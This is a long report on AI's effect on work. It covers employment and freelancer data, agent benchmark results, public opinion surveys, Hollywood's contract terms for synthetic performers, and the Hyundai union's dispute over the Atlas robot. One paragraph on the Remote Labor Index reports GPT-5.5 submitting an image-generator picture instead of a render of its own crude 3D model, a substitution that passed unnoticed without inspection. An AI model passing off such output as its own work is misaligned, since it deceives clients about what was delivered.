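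Smith's (2026) analysis for the Dallas Fed, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, also reports the beginnings of an effect. Two-thirds of the Texas firms in a May 2026 survey used AI, up from 40 percent two years earlier.

Freelancers have no employer to lay them off, so they lose income when clients offer less work. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 freelancers on Upwork. Demand fell by about 7 percent in the categories most exposed to language models. In those categories, a freelancer's education, job history and client ratings also became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who would be hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients gave more weight to price and less to expertise, so even freelancers who kept working could lose some of the advantage they had built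 up through years of good reviews.

*Work at the Frontier*, a study OpenAI carried out with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects on the platform. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but these gains and the losses on Upwork can both be real, because the people who lost work may not be the ones getting the new projects.

### How much paid work agents can finish

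Direct tests of AI systems are more up to date than employment statistics. The Center for AI Safety now lists Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8 percent on the Remote Labor Index, the collection of freelance projects described earlier. This is slightly below the figure first reported.

The projects were worth $600 each on average, and the researchers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each one. Most attempts fail, so if it spent the full $150 every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, and hiring a person would be cheaper. At $60 an attempt, each acceptable result would cost about $380. The break-even point is about $95 an attempt, not counting the cost of checking which results are acceptable.

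Checking AI's work is also expensive, because AI is not yet good at it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened each piece of work and decided whether a client would accept it. The judge passed 17.9 percent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. A client would discover the substitution only by opening the model.

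How long a project takes a person is a poor guide to how soon AI will be able to do it. Projects that took professionals longer were no harder for the AI models. The models took minutes to do some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A union can't assume that its members' work is safe because it is slow and painstaking.

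Newer models do better on a different test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which consists of 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9 percent of them, and several other companies' models pass more than 40 percent. These scores are not comparable with those on the Remote Labor Index, because the exam uses only tasks whose outcomes can be verified. Many employers pay for work that can't be checked that way, such as an advertisement that has to persuade people.

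### What the job data cannot show yet

Employment data reflect the AI systems that companies were using months or years earlier. The data in the most reassuring studies mostly end before agents could do much paid work.

| Study and measure | End of data | Result in exposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Broady and colleagues, employment and wages | 2024 | Growth |
| Hartley and colleagues, job postings | February 2025 | No significant change |
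| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, payrolls | September 2025 | 16 percent relative fall at ages 22 to 25 |
| Hartley and colleagues, layoffs | Late 2025 | No significant change |
| Upwork contracts, as reported by SmarterArticles | March 2026 | Demand down about 7 percent |

Hartley and colleagues write that workers' fears "are not borne out", but none of the forecast periods in their survey has ended. Answers from March 2026 cover events up to March 2028, and the earliest answers, from 2025, run into 2027. The researchers leave open whether workers are correctly predicting losses that have not yet happened or misreading their own experience with AI.

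Difference-in-differences also has a limitation that better data would not fix. It compares more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so it can't detect an effect that hits both equally. If programmers who can't find work take shop jobs and displace shop workers, the method will count some of the harm as part of the baseline.

A growing economy can also hide losses. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw mounting evidence in September 2026 that the US labor market recovery had regained momentum. But it is hard to tell from strong hiring whether AI has made a particular skill less valuable.

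The lead time may therefore already be over for young workers in the most exposed office jobs, but nobody has shown that it is over for most experienced workers.

### Would people accept a better machine?

Whether fear leads to lasting opposition depends partly on whether people object to how well AI performs or to its use in principle. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard tried to separate these objections in a working paper, *Performance or Principle*. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 American adults each rated a sample from a list of 940 occupations twice, first considering AI as it was and then imagining an AI that could do the job better than people and at lower cost. The paper's abstract, reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), reports 23,570 occupation ratings. That is ten per person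 but only about 25 per occupation, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than the result for any one job.

In a survey by Friis and Riley, the public supported automating 30 percent of the occupations studied with AI as it was then. Support rose to 58 percent when the AI was described as better and cheaper. They conclude that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is.

Their totals support a more cautious conclusion. At first, automation lacked public support in 70 percent of occupations, and a better machine reduced that share by two-fifths. Allwork.Space's *Americans support AI taking 30% of jobs, according to new study* (2026) reports that people still resisted automating the other 42 percent of occupations, but had strong moral objections to automating only about 12 percent. In the remaining 30 percent, some 280 occupations, people resisted a better and cheaper machine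 without strong moral objections. Perhaps their resistance had weakened without disappearing. They may also have been thinking of the people who would lose their jobs, and a better machine would strengthen that objection.

People wanted to reserve some occupations for humans however capable AI became, including clergy, childcare workers, therapists and artists. Most of these jobs involve care, ritual, creativity or the presence of another person. At the other extreme, people would already accept automating the work of cashiers and conveyor operators, even though AI cannot yet fully do those jobs. A union of factory workers would probably get less public support on principle than a union of nursery teachers, however early it acts.

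People also object far less to AI that assists workers than to AI that replaces them. About 94 percent of respondents in Friis and Riley's survey supported using AI to assist workers. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked workers about 844 tasks that they did in their jobs. They favored automating 46.1 percent of the tasks, even after considering the possible loss of their job and their enjoyment of it. In the same study, 28 percent expressed fears or other negative feelings when describing how they imagined using AI in their daily work.

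Moral objections to AI may also depend on the setting. Schenk, Müller and Keiser had 578 people judge how acceptable it was for a human, an AI or a computer program to perform a task such as diagnosing cancer. People found AI less acceptable than a human, but they minded it less in a high-status organization than in a low-status one. Their objections may therefore come partly from distrust of whoever is using the AI.

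### What happens to opposition as AI improves

If much of the opposition to AI comes from its poor performance, that opposition will shrink as AI systems become able to do the work. Suppose an insurer replaces its claims staff with software. While the software makes mistakes, both policyholders and former staff complain to legislators. Once it settles claims faster and more accurately than people did, the policyholders lose interest and only the former staff keep complaining. Public pressure for oversight would then fade, even though the insurer now uses the software for every claim and rules on monitoring, appeals and dismissals affect far more people than before.

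Workers' fear, by contrast, seems to rise as AI improves. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, people who used AI for the central tasks of their job were more likely to expect to lose that job, and those tasks are presumably where they would most notice better systems. Improvement could therefore leave fewer but more determined opponents. Neither survey shows whether the total pressure would rise or fall, because Friis and Riley's respondents only imagined a better machine, and Hartley and colleagues did not test how fear changes as AI improves. A better test would be to survey the same people about the same occupation before and after a capable system came into use.

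People can accept a machine and still want rules for it, which is one good reason to doubt the gloomier prediction. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied preferences about such rules among 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They showed people pairs of imaginary proposals and recorded which one they chose. The proposals varied at random in whether they favored safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg used the choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

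People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features. The preference held for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. It was weaker in India and not statistically significant in China. Neither people's occupations nor their political ideology made a clear difference to their support for regulating AI.

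Respondents preferred government control of AI in policing and war, but they had no clear preference between government and company control in the workplace. A union that wants a public regulator for workplace AI can count on general support for safety, but it would still have to persuade people that the government should do the regulating.

Support for putting safety first was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) similarly found in American data from 2023 that people who perceived more risk were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some systems. People who trusted the government were also more likely to support these measures, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Perceived risk may not fall as AI gets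 better at its work, because a more capable system can also do more damage. Support for oversight could therefore continue even after people stop complaining that AI does bad work.

### Threats to identity

Objections based on identity should also persist as AI improves, and might even grow. In the experiment by Złotowski and colleagues mentioned earlier, people who watched videos of apparently autonomous robots saw a greater threat both to jobs and safety and to human identity than people who watched robots under human control. They were also more opposed to research on robots. Because both kinds of threat rose together, the experiment can't show how much people would object on grounds of identity if they didn't fear for jobs.

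In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) studied identity by asking what people get from their jobs besides money. Google DeepMind supported the survey, which covered 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26 percent of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits, while a third valued the work for its own sake, 23 percent valued the company of others, and 17 percent valued status. These shares were similar for rich and poor, and for office and manual workers. One worker in five would not give up their job even for a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary.

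This is a problem for deals that offer only money. A company that guarantees its pickers' wages in return for a robot pilot removes much of the realistic threat, but workers who are proud of the job or like their coworkers still lose something. Jacobs also found that when workers expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, political pessimism and the belief that the system is "rigged" rose most steeply among those who valued their work for more than the pay.

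Two of Jacobs's other results complicate this account. Workers who cared mainly about pay had the most negative view of AI's political effects to begin with. Those who cared mainly about status would give up their jobs for the least money, a median of 60 percent of their salary, perhaps because they expected to find status elsewhere. Losing a particular job may be more threatening to a welder who loves welding than to a manager who loves being a manager. Jacobs's results are also associations measured at one point in time, so they can't show that a threat to identity caused anyone's politics.

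### From opinion to action

None of these opinions amounts to a backlash. Answering a survey costs nothing, whereas a strike costs wages.

Even a strong sense that automation threatens jobs may do little to change workers' policy views. In experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines*, a paper that predates ChatGPT, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about the effects of automation. They became convinced that it threatened jobs, but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

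That null result may partly reflect the policies Zhang asked about, none of which would restrict the technology. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024) in which describing AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulating it, but only among people who knew more about technology. Workers who fear AI may want rules for AI without wanting higher welfare spending. Both experiments measured opinions, not behavior.

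Some workers report resisting AI on the job. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) cites an April 2026 survey in which 29 percent of employees, and 44 percent of those in Generation Z, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, ran the survey with Workplace Intelligence. They defined sabotage very broadly, including both people who deliberately did bad work to make AI look ineffective and people who used AI tools their employer had not approved. Using unapproved tools looks more like enthusiasm for AI than resistance to it. Even the people who deliberately did bad work mostly acted alone, and private sabotage does not produce contract clauses or laws.

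Fear can also affect the use of AI through managers' decisions, without any protest. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed each of about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom one of three two-minute videos. The videos covered AI's benefits for productivity, its potential to displace workers, or neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then answered questions about their plans for AI and staffing.

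The video about productivity made no significant difference on average, probably because most managers were already optimistic. The video about displacement lowered managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of those who saw it scored below the neutral group's average, compared with the half expected if it had no effect. If real managers behave this way, a union's early warnings could delay a system even where the union has no power to bargain over it, and so lengthen the lead time.

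The delay might not protect anyone's job, though. Managers who saw the displacement video also lowered their staffing plans, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and both effects were larger among managers who had been expecting to hire. They seem to have become more cautious about any change. The experiment recorded managers' intentions shortly after they watched a video, so it can't show whether they would still be cautious at the next budget, or after senior executives ordered them to use more AI.

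## Hollywood actors and the AI-generated performer Tilly Norwood

Hollywood's actors struck for nearly four months in 2023, partly over AI. The contract that ended the strike included a rule for AI-generated characters, about 20 months before Tilly Norwood first appeared.

### What the 2023 strikes won

The screenwriters went on strike first. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, won a contract under which studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them when material the studio provides is AI-generated.

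The actors followed in July, and their union, SAG-AFTRA, suspended the strike on November 9. Most of the AI terms they won concern digital replicas. Studios must get an actor's informed consent to a replica and pay fairly for using it (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters*).

SAG-AFTRA's agreement with the studios, the *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), also has a clause on synthetic performers. It covers a digital character that is meant to give, and does give, the clear impression of being a human performer, but that nobody could recognize as a particular person. The clause applies only if the character is not a digital replica, no human voices it, and the studio has hired nobody for the role.

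A studio that casts such a character in a human role in place of an actor must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over payment, "if any". The union can't veto the casting. If a studio breaks the rule, the union can take it to arbitration, where a private judge decides the dispute, but the union can win only money.

The studios also agreed to meet the union at least twice a year, on request, to discuss their current and planned use of generative AI. Both sides promised to start renegotiating the AI section six months before the contract expired in June 2026, so they would have returned to the subject even if no one had created Tilly Norwood.

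### A sketch, an announcement and a condemnation

Fox Business' *SAG-AFTRA condemns AI 'synthetic performers' after artificial actress goes viral* reports that Xicoia, the AI division of the production company Particle6, introduced Norwood in July 2025 in a comedy sketch called "AI Commissioner". The video had 16 AI-generated characters, with Norwood as the star, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Hollywood performers union condemns AI-generated ‘actress’ Tilly Norwood* (2025).

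Comics Beat's *SAG-AFTRA firmly states AI can’t replace human performers* reports that on September 27, at an industry event in Zurich called the Zurich Summit, Particle6's founder, Eline van der Velden, said the company would be announcing which agency would represent Norwood. SAG-AFTRA did not condemn Norwood until three days later. The prospect of talent agents treating Norwood as a client seems to have provoked the union's statement, since Norwood had done nothing new on screen that would explain the timing.

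At that point Norwood had appeared only in short clips on social media. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald noted that people still thought a convincing feature-length performance by an AI stand-in was far off. The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA says AI "actor" Tilly Norwood is nothing of the sort* described the Zurich appearance as little more than a publicity stunt, and noted that it did bring publicity. An early backlash can publicize what it opposes, as this one did when a union of 160,000 performers drew a great deal of attention to a small company.

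In July 2026 Particle6, the company that created Norwood, announced that it had begun developing *Misaligned*, a feature film with Norwood in the lead, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*. Norwood's first film role is weak evidence that the character can compete with actors, because Particle6 was not choosing between Norwood and a human. Van der Velden said she wanted to prove that AI can support high-quality filmmaking, but only with a lot of human craft and time. If so, Norwood may not be cheap. Van der Velden's team went through some 2,000 versions of the character before the public saw it.

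### Pay, training and the word "actor"

In its statement, SAG-AFTRA said that the program behind Norwood was trained on the work of countless professional performers who had neither given permission nor been paid. Pixelated Geek's *SAG-AFTRA releases statement on Synthetic Performer* (2025) reproduces the full text, in which this complaint directly follows the declaration that Norwood "is not an actor". The complaint about training describes a realistic threat, because performers lose income they might have earned from licensing their work and may then face competition from the result. The declaration is symbolic, because the union would still not consider Norwood an actor even if a studio paid every performer whose work was used.

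According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*, SAG-AFTRA also reminded producers that the 2023 contract requires them to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic performer. Without that contract, the union could only have expressed disapproval.

According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union* (2025), Van der Velden answered that the character "represents experimentation, not substitution" and that AI is a new tool, like a paintbrush. This is a fair reply to the symbolic objection, since people don't feel insulted when a painter uses a brush, but a poor reply to the realistic one, since a tool does not need a talent agent to find it paid work as a performer. Particle6 says it will make *Misaligned* with directors, writers and editors as well as AI specialists, but the leading role will not go to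 a human actor.

The symbolic objection has since affected the wording of contracts. The 2026 film and television agreement replaces "Synthetic Performer" with "Synthetic". In the union's 2025 commercials contract, both sides agree that "performer" has always meant a human. Employers gave up almost nothing by accepting these changes, which may be why the union got them so easily. The changes could still be useful in a dispute, because a producer can't argue that a synthetic counts as one of the performers it has promised to hire.

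### A price in commercials, and a "Tilly tax" for film

SAG-AFTRA negotiated limits on the use of synthetic performers in its commercials contract with the advertising industry, dated May 8, 2025, two months before Norwood's sketch (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). Ad producers may not use a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy", and they may normally use one only in an ad that also features at least one human in a principal role.

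They must also pay for it. The producer has 30 days from the first broadcast to pay one and a half times the basic fee for making the ad, plus the minimum fees an actor would have earned while the ad ran or the advertiser kept the right to run it. The money goes to the union's health and retirement plans because there is no performer to pay. An advertiser therefore saves little in fees by replacing an actor who works for the minimum, but could save a lot by replacing a star.

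The plans must then tell the union which ad and role the synthetic performer appeared in and how much the producer paid. This gives the union a record of how often advertisers replace people, which would help in later bargaining even if the price proved too low.

For an ad with only synthetic performers, however, the contract just commits the two sides to negotiate in good faith over what the producer should contribute, if anything. An ad with no human actors could therefore cost less in fees than an ad with one actor and one synthetic performer.

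The union wanted something similar for film and television. The A.V. Club reported in January 2026 that Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's executive director and chief negotiator, wanted synthetic performers to cost studios as much as actors do. Slashdot's *Unable To Stop AI, SAG-AFTRA Mulls a Studio Tax On Digital Performers*, quoting Variety, described the idea as a royalty that studios would pay into a union fund. People soon called it the "Tilly tax".

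The studios refused to accept the tax. Two studio sources told TheWrap, for its article *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, that it was a nonstarter because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Studios have long been reluctant to agree to contract terms for a technology before they have a record of using it, and this reluctance helped cause the impasse over AI that led to the 2023 strike.

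This explanation is not entirely convincing. If the studios were sure they would never use synthetics, they had little reason to refuse a tax that would cost them nothing. They presumably wanted to keep the option open, or feared that a rate set with so little information would be hard to lower later. Advertisers had accepted a price, perhaps because they expected to use synthetics sooner, or because actors' fees matter less to them than the cost of airtime.

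The studios' position also gives a rough minimum for the lead time. If they were still calling the practice hypothetical in May 2026, actors had by then been organizing against it for at least 34 months, counting from the start of their 2023 strike, or only about seven months, counting from the condemnation of Norwood.

### How the 2026 agreement works

Negotiations began on February 9, 2026, and ended with a tentative deal on May 2, according to *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026) by the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the test and procedure that the two sides agreed on instead of the tax.

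Suppose a studio wants an AI-generated character to play a getaway driver in a film full of dangerous crashes. The clause applies because the driver is human in the story and the studio would otherwise have hired an actor. The studio has accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and has said it does not intend to use a synthetic in such a role unless doing so would bring "significant additional value" to the film.

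The studio might argue that no actor should have to sit in a burning car, but it must also show that the synthetic adds significant value compared with a digital replica. The union would ask why the studio can't film an actor in the safe scenes and put that actor's replica in the car. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that replicas and synthetics can do nearly the same things, and differ mainly in that a union member must consent to a replica and gets paid for it. If he is right, the comparison rules out most arguments based on danger or physical impossibility.

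The studio must then notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain on a strict schedule. If they can't agree and the union believes the studio has broken its commitments, the union can take the case to arbitration. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, which is a long time for a production that has already booked its stages and crew.

In arbitration, the union may seek damages not necessarily limited to what an actor would have earned in the role. This is probably the most important change from the 2023 contract, which required only bargaining over an unspecified payment.

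| | Film and television, 2023 | Commercials, 2025 | Film and television, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When producers may use a synthetic | After notice and a chance to bargain | Not mainly to save money, and normally alongside a human principal | Only for "significant additional value", after notice and bargaining |
| Payment | Negotiated, if any | Close to an actor's minimum pay | Negotiated |
| Penalty for a breach | Money damages | What an actor would have earned | Damages that may exceed an actor's pay |
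| Training AI on performances | Talks about payment | Only with the union's consent | Notice when a studio sells a license to an outside company, then talks on request |

The complaint about training has made the least progress in film. A studio that licenses performances to an AI company must tell the union and discuss payment if the union asks, but the union can't stop the deal. These contracts also don't bind AI developers that never signed them, so they don't cover much of what the union objected to in Norwood's case.

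Members approved the agreement on June 4, 2026, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)*. University of Georgia's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* puts the vote at 91.4 percent in favor on a turnout of 19.3 percent, so only about 18 percent of eligible members voted for it. Because the contract also covered pay and pensions, the vote is a poor measure of what members thought of the AI terms. The contract took effect on July 1 and runs until June 30, 2030.

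### Does uncertainty deter studios?

The agreement does not define "significant additional value", which Crabtree-Ireland presents as an advantage. He argues that a company that casts a synthetic risks losing in arbitration if the arbitrator disagrees about the synthetic's value, and that "uncertainty is itself a deterrent". The union expects the clause to limit synthetics to a few unusual cases.

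In an invented example, an actor would earn $50,000 for a role and a synthetic performer would cost $10,000 to make. A tax equal to the actor's pay would raise the cost of the synthetic to $60,000, so no studio would choose it to save money. Under the agreement, a studio that uses the synthetic without the union's consent saves $40,000 and risks paying damages.

If the studio thinks it has an even chance of losing, and damages can't exceed the actor's pay, it expects to pay $25,000 and still come out $15,000 ahead. Damages would have to reach $80,000 to wipe out that gain. If the studio puts its chance of losing at only one in five, they would have to reach $200,000, or four times the actor's pay. Legal fees and a month's delay would lower these thresholds, perhaps by a lot on an expensive production. Uncertainty alone therefore deters very little, and Crabtree-Ireland's argument depends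 heavily on arbitrators being willing to award several times what an actor would have earned.

The uncertainty will also shrink as arbitrators decide cases. An early ruling could deter studios for years if the union wins, or could give every other studio a model to copy if a studio wins.

The main dispute may become whether saving money can justify using a synthetic performer. The commercials contract expressly rules it out as a main reason, but the talent agents' summary of the film agreement lists no such exclusion. A studio could argue that a synthetic adds value by freeing part of the budget for better effects. The union would have a good reply, since the value must be "to the motion picture", but an arbitrator would have to decide.

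Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer quoted by TheWrap, sees a different benefit in the open wording. She says it lets the two sides work out the rules on real projects as the technology develops, and prepares for more concrete terms in the next contract. This is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A tax rate chosen in 2026 might have been badly wrong by 2029, but the meaning of "value" can change with the films studios want to make.

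### What the actors gained by acting early

The actors now have a procedure for a practice that the studios still called hypothetical when they agreed to the procedure. The 2026 contract keeps the main elements of the 2023 definition despite two and a half years of rapid progress in AI video, probably because the definition describes the effect on the viewer, who takes the character for a human performer, instead of a particular program. The 2023 contract also says that its AI section applies to any technology that fits its description of generative AI, whatever people call it.

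Most of these terms came from the 2023 strike and the negotiations that followed, and much less from the outcry over Norwood. The duty to notify, the arbitration, the promise to renegotiate and the price in commercials all predate the character. Norwood gave the union a well-known example of an abstract problem, which must have helped it explain the tax to members and reporters. But the tax proposal failed, and nobody can know whether the union would have secured the "significant additional value" test without Norwood.

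Acting early may also be why the actors didn't get the tax. If studios resist setting a price until they have some experience with a technology, the union might have negotiated a better price after the first few films with synthetic actors. But by then the studios might have had money invested and productions under way to defend. In 2026 they could promise to favor human performers without changing what they were doing, and SAG-AFTRA got that promise without a strike. Adamson (2026) cites the Associated Press's description of the talks as relatively "drama-free", in contrast to 2023.

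According to Swezey, Crabtree-Ireland told a labor conference in March 2026 that collective bargaining had been the fastest and most effective way to regulate AI. Bargaining was fast in Hollywood, but the agreements bind only the companies that sign them. A producer without a union contract can cast synthetic performers in every role without having to notify or pay SAG-AFTRA.

*Misaligned* illustrates these limits. Particle6, a British company casting its own character, presumably doesn't need the American union's agreement. Even a studio that had signed the contract might be able to make the film, because Norwood plays an AI being and the clause covers only human roles. Crabtree-Ireland himself mentioned synthetic characters as a case in which a producer might justify using a synthetic performer. A studio could also take a character outside the definition by hiring a person to voice it,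 although it would then have to pay that person.

If films made outside the contract find an audience, the studios that signed it will face competitors with cheaper casts. The signatory studios would then have a reason to ask for looser terms in 2030, and the union would have to defend its clause despite evidence that audiences will pay to watch synthetic actors.

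## Hyundai workers and the humanoid robot Atlas

The actors bargained over what a studio must do when it casts a synthetic performer. Hyundai's South Korean union started with a larger demand, that no robot enter a worksite without its agreement. The union announced the demand on January 22, 2026, 17 days after Hyundai Motor Group presented its robot strategy at CES, a technology fair in Las Vegas.

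### From the trade fair to a strike vote

The union's January statement was mostly about labor costs and where Hyundai would build its cars. The union argued that a company has to keep paying its workers but not its robots. The Korea Times put the upkeep of a robot like Atlas at up to 14 million won, about $9,500, a year. The union also pointed out that Hyundai planned to raise annual capacity at its Georgia plant from under 100,000 vehicles to more than 500,000 by 2028, and concluded that the company meant to move Korean production there. Hyundai said the robots would mainly do repetitive and dangerous tasks that people avoid.

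The union was objecting to a realistic threat, and its objection did not depend on Atlas working badly. It said workers would never welcome the plan, but it was prepared to let robots in by agreement, so its objection was not quite one of principle.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, saw the union's words as a protest tactic. According to asiae.co.kr's *President Lee Says 'The World Is Coming Anyway'... Metal Workers' Union Responds*, he compared the union's stance to that of the machine-breaking Luddites and said, "You cannot avoid the massive cart rolling toward us." He also predicted that the owners of the machines would become immensely rich while most people struggled to find work, so he largely shared the union's fear but disagreed about what to do.

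On January 29 the Korean Metal Workers' Union, to which the Hyundai branch belongs, rejected the Luddite label. It said the branch had only asked for discussions that its collective agreement already provided for, because it expected Atlas to affect safety, working methods and job security. This position is much milder than a ban on robots without union consent, and the union took both positions within eight days.

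Wage talks opened on May 6. Lee Min-hyung (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, reports that the union's demands included "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI". The union declared on June 12 that the talks had broken down, and on June 24 its members voted to authorize a strike.

News reports put support in the strike vote at either 86 or 92 percent. Both figures come from the same count. Yang (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union approves strike with 86.65% in favor*, reports that 34,371 of the union's 39,668 members voted yes, which is 86.65 percent of all members and 92 percent of the 37,348 who voted. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, mixes up the two by writing that 92 percent of the 39,668 members backed a strike. The Korea Times later gave the union's membership as 400,000, which must be a misplaced zero.

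### How early the workers acted

At CES, Hyundai said that Atlas would start work in Georgia in 2028 with sequencing, which means sorting parts into the order the assembly line needs them. It would move on to assembling parts by 2030.

Hyundai plans to start using Atlas for sequencing 23 to 35 months after the union's warning, depending on when in 2028 it begins. Assembly could start as late as 59 months after the warning. These dates are for first use, so the lead time is probably longer. It is longer still for the workers who went on strike, because Hyundai has set no date for bringing Atlas into its Korean plants.

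Hyundai's public displays of Atlas in 2026 were some way short of factory work. Two days after the remote-controlled appearance on stage, Atlas demonstrated carrying parts at the company's CES booth. At the annual shareholders' meeting, Hyundai displayed a model that did not move. The booth demonstration was relevant to sequencing, but it could not show how many parts an hour the robot would sort over a whole shift, or how often someone would have to step in. Many of the union's members work in assembly, and Hyundai's timetable implies that it does not expect Atlas to be ready for that work until about two years after the robot can sort parts.

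The union's argument about cost depends heavily on how fast the robot works. World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers' union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) puts average base pay at 40.45 million won a year, before bonuses. A robot that worked as fast as a person through both daily shifts would replace two workers and save Hyundai about 67 million won a year after upkeep. At half the speed it would replace one worker and save about 26 million, and at a quarter of the speed it would save only about 6 million. Those savings would have to cover the price of the robot and the wages of the engineers who look after it. The low upkeep that alarmed the union is therefore weak evidence of when Atlas will compete with its members.

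### Was it a strike over robots?

The stoppages began on July 13. Two days later, Yoo (2026) published *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*. Hyundai rejected that description. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Hyundai says humanoid robots are unrelated to the striking workers*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, the company said the union's demands concerned pay, bonuses and the retirement age, and that the possible use of robots in South Korea was not part of the talks.

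Hyundai's statement was true in a narrow sense, since the only plant with a date for Atlas is in Georgia. But the union had put AI on its list of demands in June, and the two sides had been discussing it. Edaily's *Hyundai Motor's 'future pact'* (2026) reported on July 6 that they were close to a special agreement requiring Hyundai to consult the union on AI, batteries and plant operations. Two days later, the two sides agreed to commission a study of replacing Hyundai's nearly 60-year-old hourly pay system with a full monthly salary.

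The study was also a response to automation. Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026) took its title from the workers' complaint. If robots reduce overtime, night shifts and weekend work, hourly workers can lose a good part of their income without losing their jobs. That loss may well come before any layoffs. A monthly salary would protect against it, but so far the union has secured only the study.

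Pay and older grievances seem to have kept the dispute going. *Hyundai Motor strikes again with no common ground in wage talks* (Kwon, 2026) reported on July 24 that talks had stopped over the reinstatement of dismissed workers, the retirement age and bonuses. *Hyundai Motor and union conclude this year's wage talks* (Choi, 2026), which looked back on the dispute in September, listed the same issues and the size of the pay rise, but not robots. But *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee Min-hyung, 2026) called new technology one of the key issues that delayed a settlement.

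The union also went on strike in 2025, before Hyundai had announced its plan for Atlas, though for only 16 hours. *Hyundai Motor talks to resume after summer break* (Seol, 2026) quotes an industry expert who gave a reason for the longer dispute in 2026 that was unrelated to robots. Workers at Samsung Electronics had just won a bonus settlement, which suggested that holding out works. A strike of some length was therefore likely in 2026 even without Atlas. The robot gave the union a new demand and made the dispute famous abroad, but "the first strike over a humanoid robot" is a poor description of it.

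### What the stoppages cost

The union stopped work for two hours per shift on July 13–15 and for four hours per shift on July 20–22 and July 29–31. These stoppages came to 30 hours per shift, half of the year's total. After the summer break it held six more, ending with the full eight-hour strike on August 21. Some reports give the year's total as 60 hours and others as 120, because each of Hyundai's two daily shifts stopped for 60 hours.

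Industry sources estimated that Hyundai lost production of about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (roughly $1.7 billion) in sales. Lee Min-hyung reports that Hyundai's own figure was more than 1 trillion won. The higher estimate works out to about 42 million won per vehicle, a plausible price for a new car, so it may be the number of unbuilt cars multiplied by their sale price. If so, it overstates the damage, because Hyundai didn't have to buy parts for those cars and could make up some of the production later.

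The 2025 strike cost Hyundai about 400 billion won. At the same rate per hour, a 60-hour strike would cost 1.5 trillion won, which is between the two estimates for 2026.

Nobody can say what share of the 2.3 trillion won cost belongs to the robot demand. The union stopped work over many demands at once, and it would have needed some of those hours to win the same pay rise without the robot demand. The full figure overstates the cost of resisting Atlas because it includes a dispute about bonuses.

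### What the union asked for and what it got

Hyundai and the union reached a tentative deal on August 25.

| Issue | Union's demand | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more | 100,000 won more |
| Performance bonus | 30 percent of the previous year's net profit | 400 percent of monthly base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
| Regular bonus | An increase | Postponed to the 2027 talks |
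| Retirement age | Later than 60 | 65, if the law changes |
| AI and robots | Compulsory consultation beforehand, with guarantees for jobs and working conditions | Shared information and a joint response |

The union softened its demand on robots before the settlement. In January it wanted robots kept out unless it agreed to them, and Stan still described its position in June as a demand for a veto. By August, according to Seol, it was asking Hyundai to consult it before bringing in AI or robots, which would let the company go ahead even if the union objected.

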